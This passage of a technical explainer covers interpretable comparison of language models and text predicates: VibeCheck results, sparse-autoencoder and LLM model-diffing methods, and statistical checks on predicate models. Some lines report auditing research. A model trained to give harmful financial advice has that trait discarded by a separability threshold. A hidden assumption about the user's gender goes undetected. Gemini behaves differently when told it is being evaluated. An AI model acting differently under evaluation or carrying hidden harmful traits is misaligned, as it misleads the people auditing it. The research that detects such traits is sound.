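A useful baseline for predicting preferences from the features is to always guess the model that usually wins. The last column below gives that model's win rate in each VibeCheck comparison.

| Task | Models | Names the model | Predicts the preference | Usual winner's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Llama-3-70B, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 61% | 50% |
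| News summaries | Command X and TNLG v2 | 71% | 61% | 71% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o and Llama-405B | 97% | 73% | 76% |
| Image captions | GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99% | 89% | 80% |

In the chat comparison, Llama won half the time, so a feature that only identified Llama would predict votes no better than chance. The 61% accuracy is modest, but it reflects something about the responses themselves. On mathematics, always guessing GPT-4o would have done slightly better than the regression. Llama-405B's headings and laboured steps identify it almost every time, but the accuracy figures give no evidence that they made it lose more often. In the last three comparisons, the regression clearly beat always guessing the more frequent winner only on captions. The preferences in those three came from language-model judges instead of people.

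*What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), by LMSYS, the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, also found that the traits that distinguish a model may explain little of its success. Llama 3's responses were generally friendlier and more positive than its opponents', but these traits were only slightly more common in the comparisons it won than in those it lost.

A feature's value to users can also depend on the query. When Dunlap and colleagues applied their ready-made axes to different kinds of prompt, humour and emotional language were associated with winning on writing tasks but with losing on science, mathematics and coding. A single weight for humour across all prompts would average these opposite associations.

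### Where each model does better

Developers choosing between two models may care less about style than about which one better handles their kind of query. In 2024, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus had similar overall ratings on Chatbot Arena, so the ratings couldn't show which was better for a particular kind of query. Zhong and colleagues fitted their classification model to users' queries, with the outcome set to 1 if voters preferred Llama's response and 0 otherwise.

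They asked for three predicates. Llama did better when the query "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question", and worse when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". So a programmer would have had reason to prefer Claude, even though the two models had similar ratings.

LMSYS had reached much the same conclusion with categories that people chose. Against five leading models, Llama did best on open-ended tasks such as brainstorming and writing, and poorly on mathematics and translation. It won around 60% of the time on open-ended creative questions. Its win rate against the top three models fell from about 50% to 40% as prompts met more of seven criteria for difficulty.

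This agreement is encouraging because the method learned its predicates without anyone choosing categories by hand. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies, because both analyses used votes from the same website and both used language models for labelling. One result also doesn't fit the pattern. Llama's highest win rate was on data processing, a technical task, though this category had only 19 examples.

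*BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for such strengths without using votes, by finding describable kinds of text, such as particular formatting or specialist language, that one model predicts better than another. The number of differences it found was unrelated to the gap in the models' overall predictive scores, so two models with similar overall scores may still have quite different strengths.

### Comparing newer models

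All the models in those comparisons are long superseded, but researchers have since applied similar methods to newer ones. Most of the later systems test each description separately instead of fitting weights to all of them together, so several descriptions of the same difference can pass the test.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. One language model processes all the responses, and a sparse autoencoder turns its internal activations into features. The method selects the features that are most overrepresented in one model's responses, and another language model describes them in words. A judge then checks every response against each description. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often.

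The same method can compare one model under different instructions. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, signs of structured thinking became 19 points more common in its answers to coding problems.

In these tests, autoencoder descriptions generally had larger frequency gaps than those from two methods that used only language models. The language-model methods also cost two to eight times as much. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage after improving the language-model method. In the improved version, a language model lists the differences between the responses in each pair, a clustering algorithm groups these differences, and the language model summarises each group.

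They also measured success differently, using 500 prompts that the search had not seen. A description's frequency is the share of prompts on which a judge sees the difference in either direction. Its accuracy is how often, in those cases, the difference points to the expected model. The average score that VibeCheck calls separability combines the two:

separability = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

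A rare but reliable difference can therefore get the same score as a common one that only slightly favors one model. A difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the same model scores 0.1, as does one that appears on every prompt but points to the expected model only 55% of the time.

Separating accuracy from frequency matters for safety. One test used a version of the open model Qwen trained on risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Its separability would be 0.034, so VibeCheck, which uses a threshold of 0.05, would have discarded the most important difference between the two models. A much less important difference, the retrained model's shorter responses, appeared on 83% of prompts.

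The two kinds of method performed about equally well on accuracy and frequency, but the autoencoder's descriptions tended to be more literal. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which chatbots use to write tables. A pattern-matching program that didn't rely on a language model confirmed the difference, finding tables in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer one's.

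### Testing for false and missed differences

A language model asked how two sets of responses differ will usually suggest some difference, even if there is none. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each proposed difference on new prompts. For each group of similar prompts, a language model reads 20 pairs of responses and writes one description of how the two models differ. A second language model is given this description and a response to a new prompt, without being told which model wrote the response, and scores how well the response matches each model's described behaviour. A statistical test then checks whether the scores separate the two models. Its threshold is adjusted for the number of descriptions tested, so that on average no more than about 5% of those that pass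 should be false.

They applied the method to three open models, each before and after a change. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 tested) | Passages to complete (50 tested) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
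| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero is good evidence that the test rejects invented differences, since the proposer had suggested 135 of them. Comparing two batches of responses from the same model would test this more directly. The descriptions that passed for the Harry Potter model had an average AUC of only 0.59. According to most of them, its answers had become vaguer and less accurate.

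Editing ten facts made the model often mention Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts, apparently because one of the edits concerned Albania's capital. A standard test that measures only whether the model answers "yes" or "no" showed almost no change. Natural-language descriptions of the differences cost about $0.09 each, so a developer could afford to generate them after every change to a model.

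Many of the descriptions combine several differences, and a description can pass the test even if some of them are wrong. For example, one description contrasts a model that makes sweeping claims and sometimes endorses harmful statements with a model that reasons step by step and states its ethical limits. If the step-by-step reasoning is enough to identify the second model, the description can pass even if the part about ethics is wrong. Single-property predicates are easier to check, which is a reason to split such descriptions and test each part.

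*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) starts with labels for different kinds of response and checks whether they work on new data. The researchers fixed the labels after reading 20 items in each category, then applied them to 80 more. The share of responses that fitted only a catch-all label was 10.8% on the first set and 9.1% on the second, so the labels covered new responses about as well as those they were based on. Of 124 significant differences between models in the full data, 112 remained significant without the first 20 items. The two analyses share 80% of their items, so this second check is less demanding than it sounds.

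Held-out tests can rule out false differences, but they can't reveal real ones that a search has missed. To test for such misses, Pope and colleagues instructed a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 personas. Every run produced at least one description that matched the persona, even though the prompts concerned other traits. But they had chosen personas that show clearly in writing, which made the test easier.

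Kempf and colleagues also tested their methods on a subtler trait, using a version of the open model Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this assumption and instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the responses because few of the 1,000 everyday prompts gave the model a reason to reveal it, so no method that uses only responses could have found it from that sample. A developer who suspects a particular trait needs to choose prompts that would bring it out.

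## Checking what a fitted model can be taken to show

A fitted model is a list of sentences, each with a weight, and fitting alone doesn't justify treating them as findings. Analysts should start with the checks that take the least work, because there is no point in designing an experiment around a predicate that fails on the next batch of texts.

### Testing on texts the search has not used

The search keeps predicates that correlate with the outcome in the texts it searches, so they appear predictive on those texts even if they are unrelated to the outcome in general. Suppose a shop has 400 messages, half of which ask for a refund. A search tries 100 predicates, each true of half the messages and none related to refunds. For each predicate, the measured gap in refund requests between messages where it is true and messages where it is false has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If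 the search keeps the ten predicates with the largest gaps in either direction, those gaps average about 10 points in size. On 400 new messages, the gaps for the same ten predicates, measured in the same directions, average about zero.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, call the separation between the two sets of texts a firewall. If it holds, the test is valid however the predicates were found, but it can leak. In the headline data that Movva and colleagues used, the same headline sometimes appeared in several experiments. Assigning whole experiments to one side or the other would have left identical headlines on both sides, so they made sure that no headline appeared in both. Information may also leak through the proposer, whose training data may have included a public dataset along with the outcomes. Using texts written after the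 proposer's training ended avoids that problem.

### Allowing for the number of tests

Even on new texts, a predicate can appear significant by chance. If an analyst tests 60 predicates with no real effect at the 5% level, about 3 will come out significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 95%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0008 here and keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%.

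The correction can remove most of the candidate predicates. Dell and Rambachan cite an early system for describing differences between collections of text, in which only 13 of 3,296 candidates passed after correction. Without it, about 165 would have passed even if none were real. The number of tests has to include every predicate the analyst tried on the held-out texts, even those left out of the write-up.

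The measured effects of surviving predicates can still be exaggerated. Suppose 60 predicates each raise the refund rate by 10 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The largest measured effect will be about 17 points, because the predicate that ranks first is usually one whose measurement was too high by chance. To report the size of the largest effect, an analyst needs a third set of texts or a statistical correction for having selected the largest measurement.

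With thousands of tests, the Bonferroni correction misses many real effects. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) accepts a few false discoveries to make more real ones. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder already trained on other data. It records whether each of several thousand features is active anywhere in a text, then tests all of them. If 100 out of 10,000 features had a real effect, testing at the 5% level without a correction would find those 100 at best, along with about 495 of the other 9,900, so about 83% of the discoveries would be false.

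Carlson instead chooses a small number k in advance and guarantees, for large samples, that

P(k or more false discoveries) ≤ 5%.

Setting k = 1 gives the usual protection against any false discovery, while k = 5 lets the analyst be fairly confident that at most four discoveries are false.

To set the threshold, a program simulates how the test statistics would vary if there were no effects. In each round, it draws one random number for each text and multiplies all of that text's deviations from the average by that number, so related features still rise and fall together. For k = 5, the program records the fifth-largest statistic in each round, and the threshold is the value that this statistic exceeds in 5% of rounds. The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it has to allow for any possible relation between the tests.

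Carlson reanalysed two survey experiments in which people explained in their own words why prices were rising. In the first, some had read an account in which an expert blamed pent-up demand after the pandemic. In the second, they had read a news article about either inflation or tourist attractions in Miami.

| Rule | Expert account (758 responses, 5,420 features) | News article (673 responses, 5,548 features) |
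|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 97 discoveries | 3 discoveries |
| k = 1 | 106 | 3 |
| k = 5 | 162 | 17 |

At least 13 of the 17 are probably real, but the guarantee doesn't identify which ones. It also requires k to be small, and how small depends on the data. To check whether k is small enough, an analyst can repeatedly assign the texts to two groups at random and rerun the tests. Every discovery is then false, so if the tests keep producing k or more discoveries, k is too large.

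The tests apply to activations, and the descriptions come afterwards. Carlson measures each description's fidelity by its accuracy on held-out texts and treats anything above 75% as good. In the news experiment, none of the three discoveries that survived the strictest rules had a description that scored above 75%. Accuracy is also a lenient measure, because if a feature is active in 10% of texts, a description that is true of no text is still 90% accurate. Precision and recall would reveal that failure.

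Text length is another possible problem. A longer text gives every feature more chances to activate, so a treatment that only made people write more could produce many discoveries.

### Measuring what the predicates leave out

A list can pass every test so far and still omit most of what matters. Dell and Rambachan recommend comparing its held-out performance with that of a flexible model of the same texts:

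completeness = (predicates − baseline) ÷ (flexible model − baseline).

In an example from child protective services in Michigan, five themes in investigators' case notes, such as evidence of injury, captured about 84% of the signal that an embedding model found about whether an investigator would open a case.

Their own reanalysis of inflation surveys did less well. They tested how well 20 predicates from HypotheSAEs predicted the inflation people expected, compared with 479 features the original researchers had coded by hand. All the models also included ordinary data about the respondents.

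| Features of the explanations | R² on held-out responses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.108 |
| 20 predicates | 0.147 |
| The 20 activations behind them | 0.167 |
| 479 features coded by hand | 0.184 |

The predicates recovered 51% of the improvement from hand-coding, and the activations recovered 77%. Converting the activations into predicates therefore lost about a third of the activations' improvement, although 589 held-out responses are too few to measure this precisely. An analyst who reported only the 20 predicates could say that they help predict expectations, but not that they are people's main beliefs about inflation.

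### Looking for near-duplicates

When two predicates are true of almost the same texts, their separate weights mean very little. Suppose a shop fits a logistic regression to 1,000 messages, predicting refund requests from the predicates "complains about rude staff" and "criticises staff behaviour". The two predicates have the same value for 980 messages. The table shows two possible sets of refund requests, which differ only in the other 20 messages.

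| "Complains about rude staff" | "Criticises staff behaviour" | Messages | Refund requests, case 1 | Refund requests, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 190 | 133 | 133 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 790 | 237 | 237 |

In case 1, each predicate gets a weight of 0.85, and neither is significant at the 5% level. Either predicate on its own would get a weight of 1.64 and be highly significant. An analyst who saw only the fit with both predicates might drop them both and wrongly conclude that complaints about staff don't matter.

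In case 2, 67.5% of the messages that criticise the staff include a refund request, against 30.6% of the rest. But the weights are 2.23 for rudeness and −0.54 for criticism, so a reader would naturally conclude that criticising the staff makes a refund request less likely. The negative weight comes from ten messages. Both sentences are clear, and the model's predictions for the other 980 messages are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot detect the problem from the wording or the accuracy.

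Large standard errors are one sign that predicates are correlated. A more direct check is to compute the correlation between every pair of columns, which is 0.94 for the two predicates here. The analyst can then remove one of them, refit the model and see whether the other's weight changes sharply. Reporting each predicate's effect alone next to its weight in the full model also helps. If the two conflict, the weight needs an explanation before anyone interprets it.

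A predicate's weight in a fitted model can reflect something the predicate doesn't mention. When Movva and colleagues ran the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues on restaurant reviews, the results included "describes generosity in portion sizes" and "comments on portion size". Reviews that satisfied the second predicate averaged only 0.02 stars more than the rest, but its weight in the joint regression was significant. Once the model accounts for generous portions, the remaining comments on portion size are probably mostly complaints, so the weight reflects small portions.

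Testing predicates separately avoids splitting weight between similar predicates, but it can produce duplicate discoveries. When Carlson reanalysed an experiment in which some professionals could use ChatGPT to write an email, three of the 128 discoveries were features for the phrase "I hope this email finds you well".

### Refitting the model

A model that passes a test on new texts may be one of many that would pass, since another run of the search may return a different list of predicates. Zhong and colleagues average scores over five seeds, which makes a benchmark more reliable but doesn't show whether the five runs found the same predicates.

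The best recent evidence concerns sparse autoencoders. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 of them on the same activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had one pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average because many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

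The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing four times as many of them to compensate still did less damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, and GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

As a group, however, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. Each run divided that space differently. Something similar could happen with predicates. One run might produce "complains about rude staff" and "complains about slow staff", while another produces "complains about waiters" and "complains about managers". Neither pair would be wrong, but getting one of them wouldn't show that the data naturally divide that way.

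HypotheSAEs trains much smaller autoencoders on text embeddings, so the 75% figure may not apply to it. Dell and Rambachan warn that hypotheses change from one fold of the data to another. This makes ordinary cross-validation awkward, because there is no fixed list of predicates whose results can be averaged.

To measure stability, an analyst can fit the model ten times and have one evaluator judge all the resulting predicates on the same texts. Comparing these judgments works better than comparing the predicates' wording, since differently worded predicates can pick out the same texts. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features with a close match in another run, and the same measure would be useful for predicates.

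Refitting with new seeds shows only how much the result depends on randomness in the search. If the proposer never proposes a feature, or the evaluator always labels anger as a complaint about lateness, every run will share the fault. The analyst should therefore also change the proposer and the evaluator. Changing the evaluator is simpler, because a second one can judge the existing predicates and the analyst only has to refit the weights. If a weight changes sign, the finding depends on which language model evaluates the predicate.

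### Association and cause

A weight that passes all these checks is still only an association. In the child protection data, the investigators who made the best decisions recorded evidence of adequate care 10.1 percentage points more often than the others. Looking for such evidence may improve decisions, or careful investigators may both write fuller notes and decide better, in which case telling the others to record more would not improve their decisions. Dell and Rambachan suggest training weaker investigators to look for such evidence and measuring the effect, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

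Some datasets come from an experiment, but it may answer a different question. In Carlson's first example, the researchers decided at random who read about pent-up demand, so the reading caused the later rise in words such as "demand" and "spending". This doesn't show that talking about demand changes what people expect inflation to be. The headline data also come from randomised tests, in which the website showed different visitors different headlines for the same article, so a difference in clicks is an effect of the headline as a whole. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, and using a regression to work out which of them mattered involves guesswork.

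Editing one property of a text tests this more directly. In the tests from *RewardExplainer*, adding a proposed feature to a response should raise the reward model's score, and removing it should lower the score. The table gives the share of proposed features that passed for three reward models.

| Source of the proposals | Adding | Removing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
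| Explainer trained on earlier test results | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |

Even after training, more than half of the plausible explanations failed. The passes don't seem to be due to chance, though. If the results of the two tests were unrelated, only 20–23% of GPT-4o's proposals would have passed both. Some of the proposed features therefore do seem to affect the score.

An edit meant to change one property of a response usually changes others. Adding an example makes a response longer, and removing an apology can make it colder. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) prompts the language model to improve one attribute while strictly preserving all the others, and then to check the result. This helps only as far as the model can follow the instructions.

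*RewardExplainer* cites a partial remedy by Reber and colleagues, who rewrite the text twice. Suppose a response without bullet points scores 5.0. A language model rewrites it with bullet points, and the new version scores 5.5. The model then rewrites that version without bullet points, and the result scores 5.3. The first rewrite must have improved something besides the bullet points, perhaps the grammar. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the bullet points an effect of 0.2 instead of 0.5. This removes side effects that every rewrite has, but not those tied to the property itself, such as the extra length of an added example.

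Editing text is more easily used to check a predicate than to find one. Dell and Rambachan describe how researchers altered photographs of defendants step by step to increase a model's predicted chance of detention, then asked people what had changed. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear equivalent for text, because asking a language model to rewrite a case note requires a description of the change, which is what the search is trying to find. Once the search has produced a predicate, the analyst can use it as that description.

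### Can people use the model?

Somebody may understand all ten predicates and still be unable to say what the model will predict for a particular message, because the prediction depends on the evaluator's answers and on how the weights add up. Most of the human evidence on predicate models concerns the predicates themselves, such as whether people can match them to texts or find them clear and helpful. There seems to be no published study of whether people can use a complete model of this kind, with its weights.

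Studies of related models suggest how to run such a test. The usual method is forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants study explanations of an image classifier's decisions, then predict its answers on new images, seeing only the images. A control group, which gets no explanations, is needed to measure how well people can guess without them.

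People can often predict a model's answers without understanding the model. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested people on 20 beer reviews and 20 news stories, first without explanations and then with them. The texts were chosen so that every model was 80–90% accurate on them. If a model is right on 17 of 20 texts, a participant who ignores the explanation and always gives the correct label will match the model on 17, and perfect understanding of the model would add only three more. A better test would include many texts that the model gets wrong, since only these can show whether participants understand the model or just know the subject.

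The same difficulty affects attempts to replace human participants with a language model. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model the task description, an explanation and some of the classifier's predictions, then scores how well it predicts the rest. This is far cheaper than recruiting people. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanation, presumably by classifying the text on its own. One of its prompts includes an instruction to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree".

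People who use a model need to notice when it is wrong, as well as predict its output. Clear sentences could make errors harder to notice by making a wrong mark look trustworthy. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learn to predict how an AI classifies graphs from highlighted regions, and the highlighting is 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, depending on the group. A study of predicate models could similarly plant errors in the evaluator's answers and count how many of them people catch.

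A separate trial is needed to test whether the model improves decisions. A shop could give some of its managers the predicates and weights, give others only the predicted chance of a refund request, and compare how well they handle the next month's complaints. A third group should just read 50 of the messages, which takes little time and might help as much.
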